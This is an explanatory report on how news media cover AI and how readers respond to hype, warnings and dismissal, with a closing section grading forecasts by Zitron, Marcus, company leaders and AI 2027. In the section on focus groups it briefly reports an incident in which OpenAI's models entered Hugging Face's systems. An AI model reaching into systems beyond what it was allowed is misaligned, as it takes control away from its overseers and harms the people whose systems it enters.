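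The low figures elsewhere may partly reflect how little criticism governments allow. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes Van Noort's study of Chinese state-aligned media, which found plenty of national pride and optimism and almost no mention of risk. One of the two Chinese outlets in Piper and Pearman's sample was the state-owned *China Daily*.

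Censorship cannot explain all the variation, because Europe also differs from other regions. According to Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*, CARMA found that nearly 60% of European coverage of AI risks in 2025 treated them as having a medium or high impact, compared with about 40% in the Middle East and Africa.

### Why scholars find both hype and caution

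Nielsen concludes from earlier research that AI news is generally positive and even uncritical, while Vicsek and colleagues describe a cautious press. Both can be right because they describe different newspapers in different years and use different tests.

Most of Nielsen's evidence is older than ChatGPT, which matters because coverage has grown more critical over time. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* summarises Fast and Horvitz's study of thirty years of *New York Times* coverage, up to 2016, which found that early optimism gave way to more critical reporting and more attention to ethics. The choice of outlet can matter as much as the year, as the differences between the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Washington Post* show.

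Coverage can also be commercial and cautious at once. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, a study of 18,032 articles from 15 outlets between 2022 and 2024, found that a frame it calls techno-capitalist dominated in every region. Among secondary themes, European and North American outlets put more stress on risk and ethics, and Asian outlets on education, industry and practical applications. American coverage could therefore be called promotional, based on its main frame, or cautious, based on how it differs from Asian coverage.

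Definitions of hype also differ. Vicsek and colleagues count coverage as hype only when it uses grand language and media attention is growing. A short, factual report of a product launch would not qualify, but it would fit Nielsen's description of a press that follows the industry's lead.

Results can differ depending on whether researchers code headlines or articles, even when they study overlapping periods. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* examined 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025 and found 18.3% positive and 5.1% negative, which leaves about 77% neutral. In CARMA's figures for 2025, only 30% of articles were neither positive nor negative. A headline has less room for judgement than an article, so it is more likely to look neutral. In both sources, though, positive items outnumbered negative ones by roughly four to one.

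The choice between human and automated coding can reverse a finding. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) used both methods on 1,588 articles from eight Swiss, German, British and American newspapers, published between November 2020 and November 2022. Eleven trained people read the articles and recorded each frame and whether it favoured AI. Separately, a program sorted the vocabulary into 100 topics with positive, neutral or negative sentiment, and two of the researchers matched the topics to frames.

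Progress was the most common frame in both the human coding (35.5% of frames) and the automated coding (29.6%). But the human coders judged most of the progress frames to be in favour of AI, while the program classified most of them as against it. Frames about the economy showed the same disagreement. Zai and colleagues say this happened because the program handles context poorly. For example, an article about software that detects tumours early may contain many alarming words and still be good publicity for AI. The program also attributed 33% of the voices in the debate to politicians, compared with 3% in the human coding, because it counted people as voices when they were merely the subject of a sentence.

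Newer language models handle context much better than that program did. But they can still consistently misread irony or a headline like the Danish one on robots, and a larger sample will not correct a consistent error.

### Which dangers make the news

Most news articles about AI's harms don't mention existential risk. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published by national news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Using GPT-4o, they identified 16,312 articles (38%) that described a negative effect. About half of these mentioned societal risks, and 7.24% mentioned existential ones. Existential risk therefore appeared in only about 3% of the whole sample, even though the period included the open letter asking for a pause and the CAIS statement on extinction.

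In the United States, the AI risks that a news outlet reports depend partly on its politics. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compared 7,893 articles from 69 American outlets, using political ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check.

| Risk | Share of articles, left-leaning outlets | Share of articles, right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
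| Social, economic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Malicious use | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Right-leaning outlets covered malicious use most often. Left-leaning outlets covered social and economic harm slightly more often than malicious use. Discrimination received more coverage in right-leaning outlets, but the two sides focused on different victims. Right-leaning outlets reported that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour, and that chatbots were biased against conservatives. Left-leaning outlets covered mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour, and a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error.

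Stories about malicious use followed the same pattern. Right-leaning outlets often blamed governments trying to make AI "woke", while left-leaning outlets often blamed far-right groups spreading propaganda. Both sides therefore reported AI as dangerous, and their politics influenced whom they blamed more than whether they reported a danger.

Moderately right-leaning outlets mentioned social and economic harm more than any other group, at 40.2%, so the pattern does not change steadily from left to right. The group furthest to the right contributed only 5.8% of the articles, or about 460. The researchers could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they found in the six countries, because many of the rest had disappeared or required payment or registration. Their results therefore mostly describe free news sites, whereas Vicsek and colleagues studied three newspapers that charge for access.

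The risks covered also vary by country. Social, economic and environmental harm appeared in 44.6% of the South African articles but only 25.1% of the Israeli ones. Misuse was most prominent in Australia and Britain, at about 38% in each.

### How much belongs to each genre?

The positive share of coverage is only a rough guide to the amount of promotion. An article can be positive because a reporter tested a claim and found it true, and a neutral article can repeat a company's claims without testing them. About half of AI coverage has been positive in recent worldwide data, but nobody knows how much of that half was written with little testing of the claims.

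Risk-focused coverage is easier to estimate, and the figure of about 3% suggests that it was rare up to late 2024. The July 2026 security tests and the dispute over Anthropic's conduct have probably increased it since, but neither study can show this, because the articles Piper and Pearman sampled end in September 2024 and those Allaham and his colleagues sampled end a month later. Counting articles also gives a front-page warning of extinction the same weight as a paragraph about office software, and doesn't measure how many people read either.

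Dismissive coverage is the hardest to find in the data, because researchers rarely label it separately. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* put the failures and limitations of AI systems in the same category as dangerous capabilities. In that category, left-leaning outlets tended to write about weak safeguards and unreliable products, while right-leaning ones wrote about loss of control and extinction. The category therefore includes both complaints that chatbots don't work and warnings that AI could end civilisation.

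A few studies come closer to measuring dismissal. Human coders in Zai and colleagues' study found that 16% of frames concerned scientific uncertainty or the technology's limits, the second-highest share after progress. That is a larger share than extinction had in later studies, but most reporting on limits is not dismissive. An accurate account of a chatbot's errors belongs in serious coverage, whatever the writer thinks of the industry.

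CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation and Anthropic’s ‘good guy’ play isn’t changing* reports that 69% of coverage of AI investment in 2025 was positive, despite growing talk of a bubble. Sanchis found that investment stories became more negative in the first half of 2026. She tracked 16 narratives and names four as the leading ones: AI is a productivity miracle, AI needs guardrails, AI is a trusted partner, and countries are in an AI arms race. "AI bubble" and "AI as an existential threat" were among the other 12. Her data end in June, five months before the fall in technology shares that led some commentators to declare the bubble over.

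Nearly all the evidence comes from newspapers and news websites, which may not carry the purest examples of each genre. Sanchis found that AI was becoming a more common topic in the 100 most popular podcasts, where chief executives could make their case at length. Studies of newspapers miss those interviews, along with most of what people watch on YouTube and TikTok. They would also miss nearly all of the December 2024 dispute about whether AI is "fake and sucks", because Newton, Marcus and most of the other participants published in newsletters.

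## How do readers respond to each kind?

Researchers have tested many warnings about AI on readers, but only a few pieces of praise and almost no dismissive articles. They have measured attention, belief and willingness to act, and a message that affects one of these doesn't always affect the others. For example, a warning of extinction changes some opinions when people read it on its own, but does much worse than a warning about jobs when people compare the two.

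### Attention

Many people say alarm about AI spreads because bad news attracts clicks. Sahil Bloom, for example, explains the "extraordinary virality" of AI doom by citing a finding that each extra negative word in a headline raises its click rate by 2.3%. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, calculated that figure from tests at Upworthy, a website famous for clickbait. Between January 2013 and April 2015, its editors wrote several headlines for each story and showed them to visitors at random. Because the story stayed the same, the researchers could separate the effect of the wording from that of the subject. Their main analysis covered 12,448 tests and 2.8 million clicks.

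The effect is real but small. On average, visitors clicked on 1.39% of the headlines they saw. A 2.3% increase would take that to about 1.42%, or three more clicks for every 10,000 views. Words associated with fear slightly reduced clicks, contrary to the researchers' prediction, so the study gives little support to the idea that frightening headlines attract readers. Sad words increased clicks, and angry words made no clear difference. The stories covered subjects such as parenting, entertainment and the economy, but the researchers did not treat technology as a separate topic.

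Studies of social media disagree about whether negative news gets more engagement. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why social media users like sharing negative news* reports that users were 1.91 times more likely to share negative articles than positive ones, based on 95,282 articles from four British and American news outlets. Stanford HAI's *The Data Behind Your Doom Scroll* (2024) also links negative content to viral spread, based on nearly 30 million posts by news organisations on X. But Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak (2025), in *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement*, studied 6.1 million Facebook posts from six countries and found that negative posts received about 15% fewer reactions and 13% fewer comments than other posts. Negativity made no clear overall difference to sharing.

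The findings may differ partly because the studies made different comparisons. The Cambridge researchers compared negative articles with positive ones, whereas Talaga and colleagues compared them with all other articles, including neutral news. Their study also compared different stories rather than different headlines for the same story. People may also hesitate to press "like" under a report of a disaster.

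The evidence about AI stories is thinner. The *Guardian* readership figures that Weiss-Blatt cites cover only two articles. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) looked at online searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite the publicity for the 2023 pause letter and the CAIS statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press covered Adam Raine's suicide, which led to a lawsuit over an AI chatbot.

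Searches are a rough measure, since people can read an article without looking anything up, and someone who worries about extinction may use other search terms. None of these researchers randomly varied headlines about AI and counted the clicks, so the claim that stories about AI doom spread because they are frightening is still only a plausible guess.

### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other worries?

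*Nature*'s editors and many critics who focus on immediate harms have argued that talk of extinction distracts people from present problems. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this claim, which they call the distraction hypothesis, in three experiments with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They registered their predictions beforehand, so they could not choose a hypothesis to fit the results.

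Three groups of participants read five headlines each, with short introductions. One group saw only warnings of catastrophe, another only immediate harms such as bias, and the third only benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The headlines and introductions came from real news stories, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in style.

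In Study 1, participants rated what AI was capable of causing. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question might mix up how likely an outcome is with how much it would matter, so in Study 2 they asked about likelihood and impact separately. In Study 3 they asked all three questions. The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines, and an asterisk marks a result that remained statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests.

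| Rating | Study 1 (3,000 Americans) | Study 2 (1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons) | Study 3 (4,800 Americans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm, 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI can cause immediate harm, 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm, 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The warnings made people about a quarter of a point more inclined, on a five-point scale, to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. Concern about immediate harms did not fall, and in Study 1 it rose. Even after reading about extinction, people thought AI was more likely to cause bias, misinformation and job losses than to end humanity.

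In Study 2, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. After the correction, this narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051, against 0.05). Study 3, which had more participants, found a slight rise instead. Chance is the simplest explanation, but half of the people in Study 2 were British and nobody in Study 3 was, so responses may differ by country.

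Participants in Study 3 also thought that existential outcomes, if they happened, would have about as much impact as immediate harms. This is odd, because anyone who accepted Price's arithmetic would rate the death of everyone far above biased hiring software. A ten-point scale may leave too little room at the top, or people may not picture extinction in any detail when a survey mentions it.

The experiments are good evidence against distraction in individual readers, at least in the minutes after they read. But participants could worry about every risk at once, whereas newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time. Warnings of extinction could still displace discussion of bias in both, even if no reader's concern changed. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes worded her conclusion carefully, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring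 at the expense of alertness to present problems".

### What praise, criticism and wording do to beliefs

Whole articles seem to change opinions more than headlines do. In May 2024, American researchers gave about 1,700 people a mock news article of just over 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI for health, work, public safety and education. Another 1,330 people read only a one-sentence definition. On a seven-point scale, the article on benefits raised expectations of AI's effects by 0.40, and the one on risks lowered them by 0.80. Support for further AI development rose by 0.24 with the article on benefits and fell by 0.67 with the one on risks. The article on risks also increased support for federal regulation and reduced trust in science, while the article on benefits affected neither.

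An earlier experiment used only a single sentence and a picture, and the effects were far weaker. Support for developing AI was 59% after a positive version, 55% after a negative one and 58% with neither. The longer articles probably persuaded more people because they gave more reasons. But the researchers in 2024 also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, a rule that could not exclude anyone in the control group. The remaining readers may have been more patient or more interested than the control group, which could account for some of the difference.

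Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, compared how people respond to praise and criticism of AI's environmental impact. Some of their 2,142 American participants read about AI's environmental benefits, such as buildings that waste less energy. Others read about its drawbacks, such as the electricity it consumes, and a control group read neither. A Canadian public research council helped fund the study. The effects below are in points, mostly on scales from −100 to 100.

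| Outcome | After praise | After criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Expected effect of AI on the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Expected effect of AI on humanity | No clear change | −10.5 |
| Support for regulating AI companies | No clear change | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidising AI heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |
| Preference for an AI thermostat over an ordinary one | +11.2 | No clear change |
| Intention to use AI in future | No clear change | −9.3 |

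Only criticism of AI's effect on the environment also made people more critical of AI as a whole. Brodeur and colleagues conclude that "optimism sells, but pessimism does not deter adoption", which fits the result for thermostats but not the last row of the table. Their favourable text also discussed energy-saving buildings, so it came close to advertising the products they then asked about. It made almost no difference whether the text came from a scientist or a journalist.

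*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two more experiments in which favourable messages worked, this time by telling people what scientists agree on. These experiments come closest to testing promotional coverage. But a typical promotional story repeats a company's claims about its own product, and readers may trust a company less than a scientist or a journalist.

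Critics such as Bender also object to the vocabulary of AI news, because a word like "hallucination" may suggest that a machine has experiences. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, a publicly funded study, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such words. Americans recruited through Prolific read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems. One version of the text said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

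Before and after reading, participants answered questions such as whether AI will replace workers and whether it is good for society. On 12 of 13 measures, the results suggested that the wording made no meaningful difference, and on the other they were inconclusive. Hou and colleagues note that an earlier study, which Bender co-wrote, also found no effect of human-like descriptions on trust. A single article that says a model "thinks" seems to do little harm, but such language could still matter if people read it every day for years.

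The content of the articles mattered more. Hou and colleagues gave another 97 people extracts about catastrophic risks, to check that one session could change anyone's mind. Afterwards these readers had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they had become more afraid of losing control of AI. This is surprising after such extracts, though the questions about control were different before and after. There was no control group for these readers, so the researchers could compare their answers only with their own earlier ones.

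Outside an experiment, readers often see an argument alongside replies to it. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls by a group that studies risks from AI. About 570 Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered, read an argument that AI is dangerous, and then estimated the chance again. In the first poll, which printed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 kept them the same. In the main poll, which left out the counterarguments, 20% raised their estimates and 15% lowered them.

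The polls are weak evidence that replies reverse the effect of a warning, because the first had only 40 participants and the comparison is between separate polls, not randomly assigned groups. Much of the change in estimates may also have been noise. AI Impacts included a decoy argument, which said that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, although it describes no threat to humanity. One person called an argument compelling and then cut an estimate from 26% to zero.

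The argument that experts give extinction a substantial chance, for example 5%, raised estimates the least, though campaigners rely on it constantly. Participants' own estimates already averaged 24%, and one reader of the results suggested that the experts' lower figure may have lowered some of them.

### Willingness to act

People can accept a warning without acting on it, so Trippenbach and colleagues studied which warnings would lead Americans to sign a petition or contact a politician. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the agency Blue State, and are open about wanting to build public pressure for AI regulation. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 people from online panels and weighted the results to match the population by age, education, vote and other characteristics.

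The survey tested three messages on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, people saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, people tended to reject messages about inequality and mental health, and existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

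This method ranks the 18 messages against each other but doesn't measure how persuasive any of them is. One message would come first even if none of them moved people. The test also didn't measure whether people acted on the messages, for example by signing a petition. The researchers say that jobs and children have "the highest potential to mobilize people", but their own focus groups give a reason to doubt this. Participants cared about their jobs but seldom connected the danger with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

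Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for why extinction messages fail: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and have no personal experience of an AI takeover. They acknowledge a counterexample in *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that influenced public opinion, but reply that its viewers knew about Hiroshima and that millions remembered bombed cities. If those memories explain the film's influence, warnings of catastrophe should work better once people have a real event to connect them to.

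Focus groups in the summer of 2026 gave some support to this idea. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial as they listened to show how they reacted to each line. In July, the script cited Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to support its warning of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the August sessions, Engagious replaced the three men with an account of how OpenAI's models had entered Hugging Face's systems. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

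The document does not name a client. It also gives no scores or number of participants, so a reader cannot tell how large the change was. Engagious changed other parts of the script too, including adding an open admission in August that the danger sounded like science fiction, so the incident may not account for the whole change. The incident may also have been unnecessary, since participants in July supported the proposed safety rules whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

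Promotional claims did badly in the same groups. Participants did not believe that AI would rapidly improve health, food production and economic growth, or that it would be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. The favourable texts that worked in the earlier experiments promised smaller benefits, such as better diagnoses and lower energy use, which may be why people accepted them. But Engagious describes the optimistic script as full of "weak arguments", so the firm may not have tested the strongest case for optimism.

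*UK Compass* reports a dial test of five policy messages in Britain. The strongest messages named who was responsible, what choice they were making, what was at stake and what should be done. That suggests a warning is more persuasive when it comes with a proposal, which the one-sentence CAIS statement lacked.

People at a live event spend much more time on a warning than people reading a headline do. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard talk on Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, held on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match the before and after answers of 89 of them.

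The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 gave the same answer. Newcomers' estimates changed the most. Nine of the 15 people who had known a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. Newcomers may have learned the most, or they may have had the fewest objections to a skilled speaker.

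These people had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book that predicts everyone's death. Before the talk, their average estimate was already three times the 16.2% average in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The Harvard question also included the assumption that AI companies would face little outside interference, which probably raised their answers. Agreement that the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, but it had little room to grow. Kestin and Soares had no control group and did not follow up to see whether the change lasted or anyone acted on it.

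### Should campaigners choose warnings this way?

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the online education company DeepLearning.AI, objects to such research in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*. He says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them, but he criticises organisations that survey the public to find "whatever messages will turn people against AI". He cites a large study by a British group he does not name, in which messages about warfare and the environment did better than messages about extinction, and he predicts a flood of them.

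Ng thinks one-sided campaigns lead to bad laws, and he compares them to the campaign against nuclear power. In his account, oil companies spread exaggerated fears about nuclear power, fewer plants were built, and millions of people died early from air pollution from other fuels.

Trippenbach and colleagues provide some evidence for his complaint. They recommend vivid stories of present-day harm, "regardless of how common they may be", because people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example. They also say that early warnings of "mortal danger" moved them and others to act, yet they advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children. A voter who joins such a campaign to protect jobs may not realise that its organisers are mainly worried about something else.

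But a campaigner does not deceive anyone merely by starting with the harm the audience cares about most. Ng accepts that job losses and children's welfare deserve serious attention. He also has interests of his own, since his company teaches people to use AI, and his letter supports a White House proposal to stop states from limiting AI development. His best suggestion is to ask whether a group's position changes with whatever frightens the public at the time. That test would work equally well on companies that tell legislators that AI is dangerous and tell customers that it is safe.

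### Concern and use in 2026

By 2026 many people, at least in Britain, were worried about AI regardless of what campaigners did. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that seven in ten people in the UK worry about AI's economic effects. Six in ten expect it to eliminate more jobs than it creates, and one in five think it will cause civil unrest. The samples included 2,000 members of the public and smaller groups of students, young people and employers (Simperl, *More fear than hope*, 2026). Among the general public, 30% of men and 18% of women thought AI would be good for humanity. Euronews (2026) quotes Bobby Duffy, one of the researchers, as saying that people are watching AI develop "with more fear than excitement".

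Most of this fear is about work, as we would expect from the Seismic test. *UK Compass* also found that 74% of people expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and that 59% are concerned about its effect on mental well-being. In the United States, a study by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano found that most people don't fear an AI apocalypse (PsyPost, *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*).

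Polls like these cannot show where the fear came from. Computing's *UK public gripped by fear over AI's impact on jobs* presents the King's results as "the consequences of AI companies pushing doomerism". Nearly six in ten people agreed with Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, but they may have agreed because of what they saw at work, or because a friend could not find a job. A researcher would need to know who had heard the companies' warnings, and what those people thought beforehand, to blame the warnings for the fear.

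People use AI despite their concerns about it, even to follow the news. According to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, the Reuters Institute found that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% worldwide. Only 4% of active users regularly click through to the original sources. The experiments on headlines and articles may therefore describe a shrinking share of readers, since a chatbot's summary can leave out both the alarming headline and caveats that appear late in the article.

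### Dismissive coverage

None of these experiments gave participants an article saying that chatbots don't work or that AI shares are overpriced. The nearest evidence comes from two Swiss surveys. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) found that acceptance of AI fell between 2022 and 2023 and that demand for human control rose, particularly for high-stakes medical decisions. The paper suggests that news stories about hallucinations, bias and other failures contributed. It did not test this, and in the same months people were also trying ChatGPT and reading warnings of catastrophe.

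If the suggestion is right, it counts against Newton's worry that scepticism makes people complacent. Swiss readers would have responded to stories of AI's failures by asking for more control over it, which is closer to Karpf's view that doubting what AI can do is a way to find its dangers. But a report on a chatbot's mistakes is a mild form of dismissal. It gives people a reason to want supervision, whereas someone who expects the whole industry to collapse may think there will soon be nothing to supervise. Researchers could test this with Hoes and Gilardi's method by replacing the extinction headlines with predictions of a crash and asking people whether they still want AI regulated.

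## Whose predictions have held up?

Since 2022, AI has mostly improved faster than forecasters expected. Ed Zitron, the best-known writer to say that progress had stopped, was wrong. Company leaders and the scenario *AI 2027* came closer but usually expected things too early. These predictions were mainly about what AI systems can do. Forecasts of a financial crash or of human extinction are much harder to grade.

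### How to score a forecast

A forecast needs a clear outcome and a date before anyone can grade it. If it also gives a probability, the usual measure is the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 1, and a 50% guess always scores 0.25.

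In 2022, a tournament on threats to humanity brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, so the forecast's squared error was (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst). Both groups also underestimated AI results on three benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models.

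| Result that AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability (Brier score) | Experts' probability (Brier score) |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold medal | 2.3% (0.95) | 8.6% (0.84) |
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% (0.82) | 21.4% (0.62) |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% (0.86) | 25% (0.56) |
| QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% (0.64) | 43.5% (0.32) |

Both groups would have scored better on all four by guessing 50%. But one bad score proves little, because an event with a 2.3% chance happens about once in 43 tries. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence, though a general advance in language models would raise all four results together.

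The Brier score rewards honesty. If an event's true probability is p and a forecaster states q, the average score over many such events is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term is unavoidable, and the first is zero only when q equals p. Someone who exaggerates to attract attention therefore gets a worse score on average.

By contrast, the tournament's forecasters overestimated progress in green technology. In 2024, machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Across all 38 questions settled so far, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend.

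### Zitron and Marcus

Most commentators don't give probabilities, so anyone grading their predictions has to interpret their words. In September 2026 the software engineer Dan Luu graded Zitron, whose case against the industry rests mainly on its finances, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*. Luu asked ChatGPT to list Zitron's predictions without favouring right or wrong ones. He then checked the original posts and removed predictions that ChatGPT had misread, that nothing could disprove, or that were bound to come true.

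In a November 2024 talk, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that Google and Microsoft were pushing AI because they no longer knew how to grow. Luu compared these claims with the three companies' calendar-year revenue.

| Company | 2024 (growth) | 2025 (growth) | First half of 2026 (growth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $165 billion (22%) | $201 billion (22%) | $117 billion (30%) |
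| Alphabet (Google) | $350 billion (14%) | $403 billion (15%) | $230 billion (23%) |
| Microsoft | $262 billion (15%) | $305 billion (17%) | $173 billion (18%) |

Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta all grew faster in the first half of 2026 than in 2024. Some of Alphabet's and Microsoft's growth comes from renting computers to AI companies, which Zitron considers unreliable customers. Meta has no comparable cloud business, so this can't explain its growth. The figures refute the claim that the companies had run out of growth, but they don't show that the companies' spending on AI will pay off.

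Zitron also said someone at Google should have been fired for forecasting 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot by the end of the year. Gemini reached 750 million. He thought the coding company Cursor had no realistic buyer, but it sold for $60 billion. In December 2024 he wrote that generative AI products had been "trapped in amber for over a year", and he wrote in January 2026 that models were basically the same as a year before.

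Luu left out some predictions that came true. Zitron had said, for instance, that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. Luu considered this almost a truism, since a company that spends more than it earns has few other options. Including such predictions would distort the score. Ten wrong predictions made with 99% confidence score 0.98 each, where 0 is perfect, but adding 90 near-certain predictions that come true lowers the average to about 0.10, which looks excellent. The annual State of AI Report, which grades its own forecasts at 57% with half marks for partial hits, avoids safe predictions because they "would score well and say nothing".

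Luu expects his review to contain errors, and his contempt for Zitron is obvious, but readers can check the revenue figures and user numbers. A commentary on the review, *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?*, notes that the documented errors go up to November 2025, and that most of Zitron's later predictions are unfalsifiable or not yet due. It adds that the media could choose "far more qualified, sober, and accurate" critics.

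Gary Marcus has a better record. In March 2026 the GitHub user davegoldblatt extracted 2,218 testable claims from the 474 posts Marcus had published on Substack since May 2022, and had Claude and ChatGPT score them. Marcus was right more often than wrong on the claims they could check, and did best with specific technical criticisms. Many of the claims were about the limits of existing systems, so the scores don't measure only forecasting. The dataset predates the mathematical results of late 2026.

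Sceptics can therefore have very different records. Zitron's failures and Marcus's successes are weak evidence about the other groups in Riley's taxonomy, such as the Princeton school.

### Company leaders

In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Both Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* and AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) count this as a miss. Taylor adds that simply counting lines would not be a relevant test. By October 2026, however, Anthropic had told investors that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's own code. If Amodei had been speaking only of Anthropic, he would have been about a year early at most. The disclosure is weak evidence about programming elsewhere.

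Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, would join the workforce in 2025 was another miss. But *AI 2027* made a similar prediction for the same year, that coding agents would "function more like employees", and its authors graded it fairly accurate. They pointed to Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which by September 2025 was earning revenue at an annual rate of more than $500 million. Both verdicts are defensible, because many programmers had begun to rely on agents while general-purpose agents still had few users. A clearer forecast would have specified how many workers, or how much of their work, would count as success.

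Elon Musk's predictions are easier to judge. In 2024 he said AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year. Both graders reject that prediction. In 2025 he said digital superintelligence might arrive that year and, if not, would arrive "next year for sure".

Benjamin Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, is more forgiving of executives. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), he finds that company leaders were the main group to expect too much, though only slightly too much. He suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, a reader should have expected it in six to 18. That rule would have worked for Amodei, at least at Anthropic, but not for Musk's first prediction. It would also be a poor rule for anyone making plans, because something could take three times as long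 as predicted.

The ledger's results look much worse, since only one of its five settled forecasts came true. But its editors choose the "loudest" predictions, five is a very small sample, and not all five came from company leaders. The oldest is from Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The number of American radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. That settles what happened to employment, but a system could read scans better than a radiologist without taking over the rest of the job.

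The only success is a bet that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading voice of alarm, made with the AI researcher Paul Christiano that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. According to Christiano's published account, Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more and Christiano put it below 8%. A forecast of 16% scores about 0.71, where lower is better. That is better than the superforecasters' 0.95 on this question but worse than a 50% guess.

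### How fast is *AI 2027* coming true?

Because the scenario gives dates and figures, its predictions can also be graded on pace. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared how far each measure had moved with how far the scenario said it would. If a measure takes nine months to reach a level the scenario predicted in six, progress is running at 67% of the predicted pace.

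In February 2026 they estimated that events were moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace overall, so a year of the scenario was taking about 18 months. In July, with more data, they raised the estimate to about 75%, or 16 months. Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule.

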